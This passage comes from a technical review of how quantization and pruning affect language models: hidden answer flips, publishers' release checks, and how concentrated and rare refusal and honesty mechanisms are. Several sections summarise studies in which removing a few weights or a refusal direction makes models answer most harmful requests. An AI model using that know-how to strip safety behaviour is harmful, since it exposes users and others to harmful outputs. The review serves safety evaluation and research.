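Perplexity depends only on the probability the model gives to the word that came next. A quantized model can therefore do worse on one word, better on another, and get the same score. Suppose that at each of two positions, the original model gives two possible words 50 percent each. The quantized model gives the correct word 80 percent at the first position and 31.25 percent at the second. Since 0.8 × 0.3125 equals 0.5 × 0.5, both models have a perplexity of 2. The KL divergences are 0.223 and 0.076, which average 0.15. They can't cancel each other because KL divergence is never negative.

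In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) saw this pattern in real models when they compared the log-probability of each Wikipedia token before and after quantization. The differences looked like symmetric noise, which leaves the average log-probability, and therefore perplexity, unchanged because increases and decreases cancel. When they added artificial noise to a model's log-probabilities, its generated text got worse as the noise grew, though perplexity should have stayed the same. The same cancellation could hide damage to individual features inside a model.

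### Answers that flip in both directions

Accuracy has the same weakness as perplexity. Dutta and colleagues applied six quantization schemes to chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families and ran seven standard tests. Accuracy stayed within 2 percentage points of the original, yet up to 13.6 percent of answers "flipped" from right to wrong or wrong to right.

Right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right flips can balance, even though a four-option question has three wrong answers and only one right one, because the model's wrong answers change more often. The model prefers them over its second choice by a smaller margin, and small errors easily overturn a narrow preference. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama 2 70B had an average margin of 0.758 when it was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. With 4-bit GPTQ, 9.5 percent of the wrong answers changed, against 3.7 percent of the right ones.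 Enough of the changed wrong answers landed on the correct option to offset the right answers that were lost.

Flips also correlated with worse writing, at least in the larger models. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that GPT-4 graded out of ten, Llama 2 70B fell from 7.43 to 6.80 after 4-bit GPTQ. The researchers read some answers from another 4-bit version and found that it often ignored instructions. They caution that this reading was subjective and that flips are only a warning and may not lead to visible harm.

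A refusal rate can also hide flips. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests, and after quantization it answers 10 of those 80 but refuses 10 of the other 20. The rate is still 80 percent, so testers should count lost and gained refusals separately. The margins also suggest that borderline refusals will flip first, so a test with only blatant requests could miss the change.

Some flips have causes other than quantization. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes two decision models whose answers sometimes flipped when the software engine was changed or restarted, or when requests were regrouped. A tester has to run the original model twice to find out how many flips to expect by chance.

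### How much an average score predicts

In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Almeida Felicio (2026) compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 open models with their originals and measured how often the most probable next token changed. For a given model and text, that rate grew roughly with the square root of the average KL divergence. A small disturbance of size ε shifts the gap between the top two tokens in proportion to ε, but KL divergence grows with ε².

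The conversion from average KL divergence to the share of changed top choices varied fourfold between combinations of model and text. By those figures, an average divergence of 0.01 could mean that about 1.3 to 5.7 percent of the top choices have changed. In a text of 100,000 tokens, that is 1,300 to 5,700 changes, so twenty lost refusals would make no visible difference to the count.

Part of the variation comes from how the divergence is spread across tokens. In answers to grade-school math problems, most tokens are predicted with near certainty and a few account for most of the divergence, whereas in natural text it is spread more evenly. Almeida Felicio recommends using total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities. It was close to the rate of changed choices, with a median ratio of 1.05.

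However, total variation is less sensitive than KL divergence to rare, severe failures because it can't exceed 1 on any token, no matter how much the model's predictions change. In the refusal example, the ordinary tokens would have a total variation of about 0.05, and losing all 20 refusals would raise average total variation by about 0.4 percent, compared with 10 percent for average KL divergence.

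Neither measure shows whether a change is for the better. At the same KL divergence of 0.10 on the math problems, one method of deleting weights cost Google's Gemma 3 4B 33.3 points of accuracy, while another gained it 4.8. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, express the same point as an identity for a test of N questions:

$$\text{new score}=\text{old score}+\frac{\text{answers gained}-\text{answers lost}}{N}$$

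KL divergence tracks the number of answers that quantization changes from wrong to right plus the number it changes from right to wrong, but the benchmark score depends on the difference between the two. Nikolić and colleagues, who work at the quantized-model publisher ByteShape, tested 28 quantized versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral Small 2, a coding model. Across all versions, higher divergence was associated with lower benchmark scores, with rank correlations of −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral. Among the versions closest to the original models, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, and neither was distinguishable from chance. Using the 99th percentile of divergence instead of the average, or measuring divergence only on the model's responses, didn't help.

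Those groups had only 17 and 16 versions, so a modest relationship could have gone undetected. The benchmarks also measured ability, not refusal. But people mostly choose among versions in this range, and if the average can't be used to rank them on the tasks they are used for, there is little reason to expect it to work for safety.

### What publishers check before release

Average perplexity is the weakest test, but the tools make it the easiest to run. By default, llama.cpp computes only average perplexity and its uncertainty. To get KL divergence, the user must first record the 16-bit model's outputs on the whole text.

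Larger publishers have moved beyond perplexity. Unsloth, which publishes quantized versions of most popular open models, set out in 2025 to lower average KL divergence with as little extra file size as possible because, according to its documentation, KL divergence correlates with flips. Unsloth also cut the maximum divergence of one Qwen3.5 file by 51 percent by making the file 8 percent larger, according to AI-Radar. Unsloth advertises that files made with its November 2026 method are 10 to 15 percent more accurate than other files of the same size.

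Smaller publishers use similar scores to compete. AtomicChat reported an average KL divergence of 0.0325 for its 13.8 GB version of Qwen3.8-27B, against 0.0484 for Unsloth's file of the same size. The model card for *Qwen3.8-27B — FP8 block + AWQ* separates near-ties from cases where the quantized model confidently disagrees with the original. Adding an AWQ step cut confident disagreements from 1.45 to 0.79 percent of 142,727 token positions. If quantization removes a refusal, that would often show up as a confident disagreement, so this score is more relevant to safety than the average, provided the test text includes harmful requests.

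Other publishers report how much of the original model's benchmark score the quantized version keeps. A card on FriendliAI's *Qwen3.8 27B W4A16 AWQ GPTQ* page lists 98.5 percent "recovery" on one math test and 91.1 percent on another, where the score fell from 93.3 to 85.0. Among companies that run models for customers, Fireworks AI prefers divergence measures and adds task-based ones, according to *How Fireworks evaluates quantization precisely and interpretably*. Together AI tells customers that the loss at 8 bits is too small to measure for most chat uses.

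Some hosts have found the usual benchmarks too narrow even for ordinary work. Umans' *GLM-5.2 NVFP4* describes a 4-bit model whose card listed scores on five benchmarks, all within about a point of the 8-bit version's. None of the benchmarks involved the long chains of dependent steps that Umans' customers use the model for. After running its own tests, the company recommended the 8-bit version.

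None of these scores measures how often a model refuses requests. *Beyond Perplexity* (Xu and colleagues, 2024) recommended reporting safety results alongside perplexity. It found that compression could reduce one kind of harmful output while worsening another, and that an overall safety score could hide changes for particular groups of people. Reporting both perplexity and safety would catch cases like Kadadekar's, in which some models kept their quality scores but refused less often.

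### The OpenRouter test

OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to companies hosting open models, tested Qwen3.8-27B in November 2026 and detected no effect of quantization on task success.

The number of tasks and flips determines how reassuring such a result is. If 50 of 500 outcomes flip, chance alone can produce a net change of 14 tasks, or 2.8 percentage points, in either direction, so a real loss of that size could go undetected.

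Models can also behave differently even when they succeed at tasks equally often. Separately, collectgarbage compared versions of GLM 5.2 on OpenRouter in *Quantized endpoints charge less per token but more per answer* and found that 4-bit versions used 6 percent more tokens per problem and produced measurably different output. OpenRouter also publishes ongoing scores for each host on a science exam and an airline customer-service test, according to Moustafa (2026) in *So you want to use OpenRouter?*. DeepSeek's own service scored 81 percent on the airline test, while another host of the same weights scored 58 percent. The hosts differ in software as well as precision, so quantization may not be the reason.

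Task success measures whether a model completes legitimate work. A model that had stopped refusing harmful requests could complete just as much of it, so the November result doesn't show whether the quantized versions still refuse them.

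## In what sense safety behavior is sparse, rare or weak

The calibration argument holds only if ordinary text rarely activates safety behavior. The research that seems to support this often shows instead that refusal depends on few weights, on one direction in the activations, or on the first words of an answer. These findings could all be true even if every sentence of a Wikipedia article activated safety behavior.

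### Five properties that can come apart

A behavior might depend on only a few weights or a few independent directions in the activations. Only a few output positions might determine whether it occurs. Ordinary text might rarely trigger it, or its signal might be weak even when it is triggered. None of these properties implies the others, as some invented examples show.

| Property | Example that has this property and lacks the other four |
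|---|---|
| Few weights | A hundred weights out of billions, each reading a different channel that is strongly active on every token |
| Few activation dimensions | One direction for the language of the text, spread over all 4,096 channels and strong at every word |
| Few output positions | The choice of each sentence's first word, which draws on much of the model |
| Rare triggering | Reading Welsh, which takes many weights and directions but hardly ever comes up in English text |
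| Weak signal | A slight formality of tone, present at every word and spread widely, but small beside other activations |

The layer objective treats rare signals and weak ones alike. In the earlier worked example, the safety direction is active at strength 10 on 1 token in 10,000. It gets the same protection as a signal of strength 0.1 on every token.

The choice of calibration text is the likely cause only if safety behavior is rarely triggered, though. Round-to-nearest, which uses no calibration text, can also damage a weak signal, because the rounding errors of stronger signals in the same layer can swamp it. A strong signal that seldom appears would easily survive round-to-nearest, and would be at risk only from a method whose calibration gave it little weight.

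Behavior concentrated in a few weights is more fragile under any kind of rounding, with or without calibration, because there are fewer errors to cancel each other out. Suppose a refusal depends on 10,000 equal contributions, each with an independent error of 10 percent. The errors mostly cancel, and the total is off by about 0.1 percent. With only 100 contributions, it would be off by about 1 percent.

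### Few weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for weights in Llama 2 Chat that mattered for refusing harmful requests but not for following ordinary instructions. In the 7B model, disabling such weights, fewer than 3 percent of the total, raised the attack success rate to nearly 100 percent. Average accuracy on six general tasks stayed above 50 percent, compared with 58 percent before. They got a similar result by treating each weight matrix as a sum of simple components, called ranks, and removing fewer than 100 of 4,096, or about 2.5 percent.

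The 3 percent is what remained after Wei and colleagues set aside the weights that refusal shares with ordinary tasks. When they selected weights by their importance for refusal alone, general accuracy fell to about 35 percent, so many of the weights most important for refusal are evidently important for ordinary tasks too. Calibration on ordinary text would tend to protect those shared weights, so the calibration argument applies only to the separate ones.

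*Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar concentration in Llama 3 8B Instruct. Adding random noise to the 1 percent of weights rated most important for safety raised the attack success rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 15.3 to 59.1 percent. The same noise on a random 1 percent of weights raised it only to 15.6 percent, and on a random 5 percent to 16.5 percent. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, noise on the top-rated 1 percent raised the rate from 3.2 to 24.2 percent, and the important weights were in a different part of the network than in Llama. Like noise on random weights, quantization does not target safety, but it alters nearly every weight, including the 1 percent most important for safety.

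*SafeSeek* (2026) reports an even smaller set in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, consisting of 0.32 percent of attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) and 1.38 percent of neurons. Without them, the attack success rate rose from 0.8 to 96.9 percent.

These studies may not all be finding the same weights. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) ran four published methods for locating safety in a model on ten sets of harmful requests. They could not reproduce the method that works with whole layers. For the other three, they divided the number of weights that appeared in all ten results by the number that appeared in any of them. A stable safety region would give 1, but most settings gave between 0.28 and 0.72. The overlap shrank when they excluded weights that ordinary tasks also use, in one case from 0.29 to 0.18.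 They conclude that a well-defined safety region may not exist, or that current methods can't find it.

However, their measure can give a low score even when the results mostly overlap. Suppose each of the ten results contains 100 weights, of which 80 are common to all ten and 20 appear in no other result. The score is then 80 / (80 + 200), or 0.29. The low scores therefore rule out a sharply bounded region, but not a substantial common core.

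### One direction or several

A refusal direction is the direction in activation space along which the difference between harmful and harmless requests best predicts refusal. Researchers usually estimate it by subtracting the average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones. *Minionese* (2026) credits Arditi and colleagues (2024) with showing that a single such direction controls refusal in chat models. Increasing activity along it made the models refuse harmless requests, and reducing that activity made them answer harmful ones.

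*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026), a replication, supports this for safety refusals but not for refusals in general. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, one direction controlled refusals of harmful requests about as well as two, three or five did. But the models can also refuse harmless questions when instructed to refuse everything, and five directions weren't enough to control those refusals.

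A single direction can be enough to control refusal without being the only one that can. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found several directions that influence refusal independently, as well as cones in which every direction influences it. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, including refusals of incomplete requests and of tasks the model can't do. The typical cosine similarity between two of these directions was 0.4 to 0.6, yet strengthening any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in much the same way. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced.

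*The Channel Geometry of Refusal* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou) offers a way to reconcile these results. It places refusal in 11 models, with 3.8 to 72 billion weights, on a spectrum from concentrated to distributed, and attributes a model's position to its post-training recipe rather than its architecture. If that is right, two models with the same architecture could differ in how vulnerable refusal is to rounding.

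For calibration, what activates the directions matters more than how many there are. *Minionese* also summarizes work by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who separated a direction for the harmfulness of a request from a direction for refusing it. The harmfulness direction appears at the request, and the refusal direction appears at the tokens that follow it. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it. Web pages about bombs or fraud might regularly activate the harmfulness direction without activating the refusal direction.

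### The first words of an answer

Most refusals are decided in the first few tokens. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful requests to two chat models. Llama 2 7B Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 percent of the time, and Gemma 7B began with "I am unable" 96.7 percent of the time. When each chat model and its base model, the version before safety training, were given the same harmful answers, the KL divergence between the two was much higher on the first few tokens than on later ones.

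Even in a base model, the opening words of an answer strongly affect whether the answer is harmful. Llama 2 7B without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the requests. When the researchers started its answer with a stock refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1 and 16.4 percent, depending on the phrase. Safety training can therefore prevent many harmful answers by changing only how the model begins them.

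Training can reduce this concentration. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order of the training material and measured how strongly training had suppressed unsafe tokens. Between positions 20 and 100 of the answer, average suppression across three models rose from 3.3 with standard training to 9.0 with the new order. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that although the output may change only at the start, a model's internal recognition of harm can grow clearer as a harmful answer gets longer. This signal appeared mainly at the special tokens that introduce the assistant's turn, when researchers inserted them partway through an answer, and much less in the words of the answer itself.

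A behavior that depends on only a few output positions is also somewhat rare, even in text full of it. In a 50-token refusal, the decisive first token makes up 2 percent of the text, so a calibration sample of nothing but refusals would still give that token little weight.

### What calibration text contains

Calibration text usually comes from WikiText, C4 or the Pile, a large mixture of books, papers, code and web pages. For example, *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) followed AWQ's original method and calibrated on the Pile. In that study, the refusal direction stayed in the same place in the network after quantization.

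Calibration samples drawn from web text probably include some toxic passages. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) classified 3 million web pages and labeled 2.11 percent of those from C4 as toxic, compared with 4.1 percent of those from Common Crawl, a largely unfiltered web archive. If passages are toxic as often as pages are, GPTQ's original sample of 128 passages from C4 would contain between two and three toxic ones on average, and about 93 percent of such samples would contain at least one.

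But a hateful web page isn't a harmful request to an assistant, and it contains no refusal to continue. Researchers assembled WikiText-2, C4 and the Pile before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so these datasets can't contain its refusals. They do contain people refusing things in novels, court records and forum arguments, but without the special tokens used to format chats. Nobody seems to have published a count of refusals in any of the three.

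The best evidence that refusal is rare in such text is indirect. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that reconstructs a model's activations from a few features in a large dictionary. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) compares two of them trained on the same small model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. Each had 32,768 features and learned from 400 million tokens, one from the Pile and the other from real chats. The chat version had a feature that fired at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The closest match in the Pile version was less clean and fired on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". The Pile version needed more than 32 features to reconstruct the refusal direction better than a single feature from the chat version did.

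Kissane and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder didn't use one of its limited number of features for harmful instructions because these are much rarer in the Pile than harmful text in general. This may be relevant to quantization because the autoencoder was also optimized to keep an average squared error small, and it represented refusal less precisely as a result. But they tested only one small model with one dictionary size, and inferred the rarity instead of measuring it.

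By contrast, *Base LLMs refuse too* found that base models refused 48 percent of harmful requests and 3 percent of harmless ones, compared with 90 and 3 percent for chat models. In Qwen1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, chat training strengthened an existing refusal mechanism. General text must therefore have contained something like refusal often enough for the models to learn it. However, recent pretraining text may include chatbot answers copied onto the web, which older calibration sets lack. Pretraining also covers far more text than a calibration sample, so even a very rare pattern in it can affect the model.

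A direct measurement would be the share of calibration tokens on which refusal features are active. There appears to be no published figure for WikiText, C4 or the Pile. Joad and colleagues measured how often refusal features were active, but only at the token just before the model's response, on prompts they chose because the model refused or answered them.

Many features rarely fire. *Llama Scope* (2024), which presents a set of autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, treats it as normal for about 10 percent of features not to fire once in 100,000 tokens. It also aims for fewer than 2 percent of features to fire on more than a tenth of tokens. So if refusal features turned out to be rare, many other features would be too, and rarity alone wouldn't explain a disproportionate loss of safety.

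### Activity on harmless text

One objection to the idea that refusal is idle on ordinary text is that the refusal direction may also encode harmlessness. If harmful requests lie toward one side of the direction and harmless ones toward the other, the model's position along it carries information on every request. In Kissane and colleagues' chat autoencoder, one of the three features that contributed most to the refusal direction fired at the end of harmless instructions.

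The objection has merit because the layer objective depends on the size of an activation, not its sign. Suppose the activation along the refusal direction is 6 on harmful requests and −2 on all other text. Its mean square on ordinary text is then 4, which could make it one of the better-protected directions in the layer, even though the calibration sample contains no harmful requests.

A nonzero activation on ordinary text may not protect the refusal direction from GPTQ's weight errors if that activation never varies. Suppose the activation along the refusal direction is −2 on ordinary text and 6 on a harmful request, while a second direction has an activation of 2 on all text. A weight error of ε along both directions changes the output by −2ε + 2ε = 0 on ordinary text, so it doesn't add to the output error that GPTQ minimizes. On the harmful request, the same weight error changes the output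 by 6ε + 2ε = 8ε. To prevent this, the activation along the refusal direction must vary across ordinary text, independently of other directions. News reports about crime might provide that variation, but a sample of uniformly mild articles might not.

Kissane and colleagues' Pile autoencoder also had a feature for the end of harmless instructions, but they had wrapped every passage of the Pile in the special tokens of a chat, and much of the feature's activity was on those tokens. Ordinary calibration text doesn't include them, so a refusal direction could be active in every real conversation but almost constant during calibration.

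Measuring how much ordinary text activates refusal would take little extra computation. A quantizer already computes the necessary activations, so a tester would only have to project them onto a known refusal direction and record the mean square and variation of the results. Without that measurement, the claim that ordinary text does not activate refusal is plausible for the decision to refuse but doubtful for the recognition of harm.

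### The strength of the signal

The signal that a request is harmful doesn't look weak inside the model. Wei and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama 2 7B Chat. For more than half of the heads, the classifier told harmful requests from harmless ones with over 95 percent accuracy. Information about harm is therefore available in much of the network, even though few weights serve safety alone.

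High classifier accuracy shows that a signal is clear, but not necessarily that it is strong. A tiny difference is easy to detect when little else varies, and rounding adds variation. Some of the classifiers may also have detected harmful words rather than a judgment about the request. Signal strength probably also varies between models. Xu and colleagues found that the channels carrying refusal overlap with unusually large activations in some models but not others.

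### Honesty

An assistant that doesn't know a fact can admit it or make something up. There is less evidence about what happens inside the model in these cases than there is for refusal. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked small open models 784 factual questions. Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 correctly, admitted ignorance on 147 and gave wrong answers to 402.

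Kazei then tried to predict, from the activations before the first word of the answer, whether the model would admit ignorance or give a wrong answer. A classifier can do well at this from the question alone, so he compared the activations with the best of four baselines that used only the question's wording and category. The activations added 7.4 percentage points of accuracy for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B. For Llama 3.2 3B they added 2.2 points, which was within the noise, although they added 18 to 25 points for the same model on two other sets of questions.

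As with safety refusals, a few dimensions are enough to influence whether a model admits ignorance. Kazei found three directions in Qwen3-1.7B, 50 to 81 degrees apart, that could each make most responses that had been wrong answers open with what sounded like an admission of ignorance. Only about a third of those openings led to a real admission, and in the rest the model went on to answer anyway. The first words seem to have less influence on the rest of the response here than in safety refusals, though the two studies used different models and tests.

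The signal was also fairly strong. The two directions along which Qwen3-1.7B's activations varied most across the questions were enough to tell admissions from wrong answers with 86.9 percent accuracy, compared with 73.2 percent for always guessing "wrong answer".

A related idea is a truth direction, which would separate true statements from false ones or correct answers from wrong ones. According to Kazei, classifiers in earlier studies predicted correctness from activations with a reported accuracy of 80 to 90 percent. With his stricter baselines, the activations of Qwen3-1.7B added about 3 points or less. The activations of Llama 3.2 3B added 21 to 25 points on the two other sets, and most of that signal carried over between sets of questions. Whether a model has a general signal of correctness evidently depends on the model.

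Honesty and refusal may rely on some of the same internal mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues report that suppressing the usual refusal direction lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions, in all seven models they list. Gemma 2 9B fell from 61.1 to 52.8 percent. Its score fell only to 56.7 percent with a direction they optimized to have fewer side effects, so part of the larger drop came from the imprecise choice of direction.

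Ordinary text probably activates some of the mechanisms behind honesty more often than those behind refusal. Kazei cites work by Ferrando and colleagues (2025) on Gemma 2, in which features for familiar people and things suppressed admissions of ignorance. WikiText is full of names, so calibration on it should activate such features constantly. Predicting any text also involves some uncertainty about each next word, but that uncertainty is a poor indicator of ignorance. In Kazei's tests, the average token had a probability of about 0.90 in correct answers and 0.86 in the others, and admissions of ignorance were fluent and confident.

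The admission itself may be as rare in calibration text as a refusal is. All 147 of Qwen3-1.7B's admissions came in response to questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all such questions named a year. If a recent date is part of the trigger, text collected before 2022 can't supply it. As with refusal, no one seems to have published how often these features fire on calibration text. A single rate might be of limited use, because *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* found that Gemma 2's features for whether a question can be answered transferred inconsistently from one kind of question to another.

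## Whether rarely used features, words and experts lose more

Even if refusal features seldom fire on ordinary text, quantization might not damage them more than other features. The evidence on whether rarely used features, words and experts lose more is mixed, and none of the studies described here measured refusals. Two studies of internal features found that rare ones survived at least as well as common ones, while a study of vocabulary found that small models compressed to about 2.6 bits per weight lost the meanings of rare words first. The argument that calibration neglects what is rarely used looks strongest for mixture-of-experts models, where some experts receive almost no calibration text.

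### What a sparse autoencoder does

A model represents more properties of a text than a layer has channels, so each channel carries a mixture of them. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the mixture. One common design, leaving out a normalization step, turns a layer's activations x into a longer list z and then rebuilds them:

$$z=\operatorname{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

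TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts both matrices to bring the rebuilt activations x̂ close to the originals. Each entry of z is one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction in activation space. Since only a few features can be active at once, each tends to specialize in something recognizable, such as a language or the end of a harmful request. Researchers work out what a feature tracks by reading the passages that activate it.

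An autoencoder can reveal damage that output scores miss, because it shows whether a feature still responds to the same text after compression. But its features are only one of many ways to divide up the activations, and a second autoencoder trained on the same model will usually divide them differently.

### Feature survival from 8 bits to 4

Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, applied the same autoencoder to a model before and after round-to-nearest quantization. Both versions processed the same Wikipedia text, so any change in a feature came from the rounded weights. Duan tested Pythia-70M, a tiny research model, on about 200,000 tokens and Google's Gemma 2 2B on about 500,000.

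For each feature, Duan computed the correlation between its activations in the two versions across all tokens. Duan classified a feature as surviving if the correlation was above 0.9, degraded if it was between 0.5 and 0.9, and damaged if it was below 0.5.

| Bits | Pythia: change in perplexity | Pythia: features surviving | Gemma: change in perplexity | Gemma: features surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
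| 8 | +1.0% | 98.3% | +2.6% | 99.1% |
| 7 | +2.3% | 86.3% | −5.6% | 81.3% |
| 6 | +14.7% | 62.4% | +4.0% | 51.3% |
| 5 | +71.2% | 38.0% | +17.7% | 27.7% |
| 4 | +371.1% | 14.5% | +46.1% | 12.4% |

At 7 bits, Gemma's perplexity improved even though 18.7 percent of its features had degraded. At 6 bits, nearly half had degraded, but none had fallen below 0.5, so rounding had not destroyed any. At 4 bits, 54.7 percent were damaged.

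The improvement in perplexity may not mean much. Before quantization, Gemma's perplexity in this test was 459, against 68 for Pythia, a model about thirty times smaller. Different vocabularies make perplexities hard to compare between models, but a gap this large suggests that the setup suited Gemma badly. A second test with more context lowered Gemma's perplexity to 46, which is still high, and again showed an improvement at 7 bits. The correlations don't depend on the perplexity scores, so the feature results can hold even if those scores are unreliable.

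The quantization in the table is also harsher than the bit-widths suggest, because Duan used one scale factor for each output of a layer, whereas common formats use one for every 32 to 256 weights. Layer depth matters too. In Pythia at 6 bits, 62 percent of features survived at the layer used in the main test, but over 99.9 percent survived two layers earlier, which suggests that errors build up as activations pass through the network.

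Duan then tried to predict which features would survive at 6 bits, using only statistics from the original model. Given one feature that survived and one that didn't, a simple classifier ranked the surviving feature higher 92 percent of the time for Pythia and 97 percent for Gemma. The best single predictor was peak activation, the highest value a feature reached on the text. In Gemma, 5 percent of the features in the lowest quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 92 percent in the highest quarter.

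Rarer features were more likely to survive, and the classifier's weight on rarity was positive even after accounting for activation strength. Duan acknowledges that this weight is hard to interpret because the predictors overlap. A feature's mean activation is its firing rate times its average strength when it fires, so among features with the same mean, the rarer ones must fire more strongly. The weight on rarity may therefore partly reflect strength.

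The correlation score doesn't seem to create this pattern by itself. Suppose a feature has the same strength whenever it fires, and rounding adds a random error of 30 percent to each firing. If the feature fires on a fraction p of tokens, the correlation is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+0.09/(1-p)}}$$

This comes to 0.96 for a feature that fires on 0.1 percent of tokens, 0.95 for one that fires on 10 percent, and 0.73 for one that fires on 90 percent, though few features fire that often. Rounding can also make a feature fire where it didn't before, and these false firings lower a rare feature's score more than a common one's.

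These results support the earlier expectation that round-to-nearest puts weak signals at risk, but not strong signals that are rare. The same seems to hold for other crude forms of compression. Duan compared 6-bit rounding with magnitude pruning, which deletes the smallest weights, at similar perplexity. Of the features lost under at least one method, 86 percent in Pythia and 79 percent in Gemma were lost under both.

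### Rare features after pruning

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, had already reported that rare features survive pruning better than frequent ones. They pruned Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B using two methods, magnitude pruning and Wanda. Wanda scores each weight by its size times the typical activation of its channel, which they measured on 300,000 tokens of educational web text. It therefore uses calibration text much as AWQ does.

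Unlike Duan, they trained new autoencoders on each pruned model and looked for matching features. Two features matched if each was the other's nearest neighbor and their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They then sorted the original model's features into fifths by firing rate.

| Model and pruning | Perplexity before and after | Rarest fifth surviving | Most frequent fifth surviving |
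|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, magnitude, 30% of weights | 64.2 → 333 | 76.0% | 14.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B, Wanda, 30% | 64.2 → 822 | 85.2% | 35.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda, 30% | 17.7 → 20.9 | 95.7% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, magnitude, 50% | 17.7 → 2,583 | 77.2% | 1.5% |

In 11 of 17 conditions, feature survival fell with each increase in firing rate. Borobia and colleagues suggest that frequent features encode generic information in weights that many features share, so deleting any of those weights disturbs the frequent features. A rare feature might depend on a more specialized set of weights that pruning is less likely to remove all at once. Borobia and colleagues advise developers who care about a safety-relevant feature to check its firing rate, since rare features are much more likely to survive.

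That advice rests on a doubtful measurement. The model in the last row of the table can barely predict text, yet more than three quarters of its rarest features count as surviving, so those features can't have been much use to it.

The way Borobia and colleagues trained their autoencoders may explain this result. Two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting points shared only 1.1 to 3.9 percent of their features, while autoencoders for an original model and a lightly pruned copy shared 50 to 80 percent. Borobia and colleagues take the difference as proof that they were measuring real effects of pruning. But they used the same random seed as the reference across conditions, so the autoencoders for the original and pruned models may have started from identical directions. A feature that seldom fires receives few training updates and could stay close to where it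 started. It would then match its counterpart even if the pruned model had lost the property the feature was supposed to track. Matching rare features between autoencoders trained with different seeds would show how much of the effect remains.

Their test of whether surviving features matter more was also weak. They removed one feature at a time and measured the KL divergence in the model's output. In Gemma 3 1B, the divergence was 0.695 for well-matched features and 0.696 for poorly matched ones. But each removal also replaced the model's real activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which left 37 percent of their variance unexplained. This reconstruction error probably accounts for most of both figures and could hide any difference between the features.

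Duan used a fixed autoencoder, which avoids the matching problem, so Duan's result is the better evidence that rare features aren't especially fragile. But Duan tested only round-to-nearest, so we can infer little from it about calibration-based methods such as GPTQ, which could give rare features less protection.

Duan also left out the rarest features, counting only those that fired on more than 0.1 percent of tokens, which for Gemma meant about 500 of the 500,000 tokens. Only 7,144 of 16,384 features passed. A refusal feature that fired on 1 token in 10,000 would have been excluded, and some refusal features may never fire on Wikipedia text. Neither study picked out safety-related features, so we can't tell from them whether those features are strong enough to survive.

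### Rare facts and rare words

Tests of factual knowledge give different results, though not consistent ones. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with 8 to 9 billion weights on factual questions about well-known and obscure subjects, before and after compression by 11 methods. It measured retention, the compressed model's accuracy as a share of the original's. If accuracy falls from 50 to 40 percent on well-known subjects and from 20 to 18 percent on obscure ones, retention is 80 percent for the well-known subjects and 90 percent for the obscure ones, even though the compressed model is still more accurate on the well-known ones.

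On PopQA, a set of questions graded by popularity, compressed models usually retained obscure facts better than popular ones. With three 4-bit quantization methods, including GPTQ and AWQ, retention for every popularity group was within 5.3 percentage points of overall retention. The differences were much larger with pruning methods that delete weights in a fixed pattern, where retention of obscure facts was 22.7 to 39.5 points above overall retention. The ordering was less consistent on a second set of questions.

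Some of the correct answers may be guesses. A model that knows nothing about an obscure politician can still guess the right occupation from the wording of the question, and it can make the same guess after compression, so a correct answer doesn't always show that knowledge survived. Still, these results don't suggest that 4-bit calibrated quantization of a mid-sized model erases rare facts before common ones.

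Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, found the opposite for rare words in smaller, more heavily compressed models. They tested 27 models with 0.35 to 14 billion weights in GGUF, the file format that llama.cpp uses, at precisions down to about 2.6 bits per weight. They asked each model to write sentences using 429 rare English words, such as "pusillanimous" and "recondite", and, in a separate task, to define each word in a sentence.

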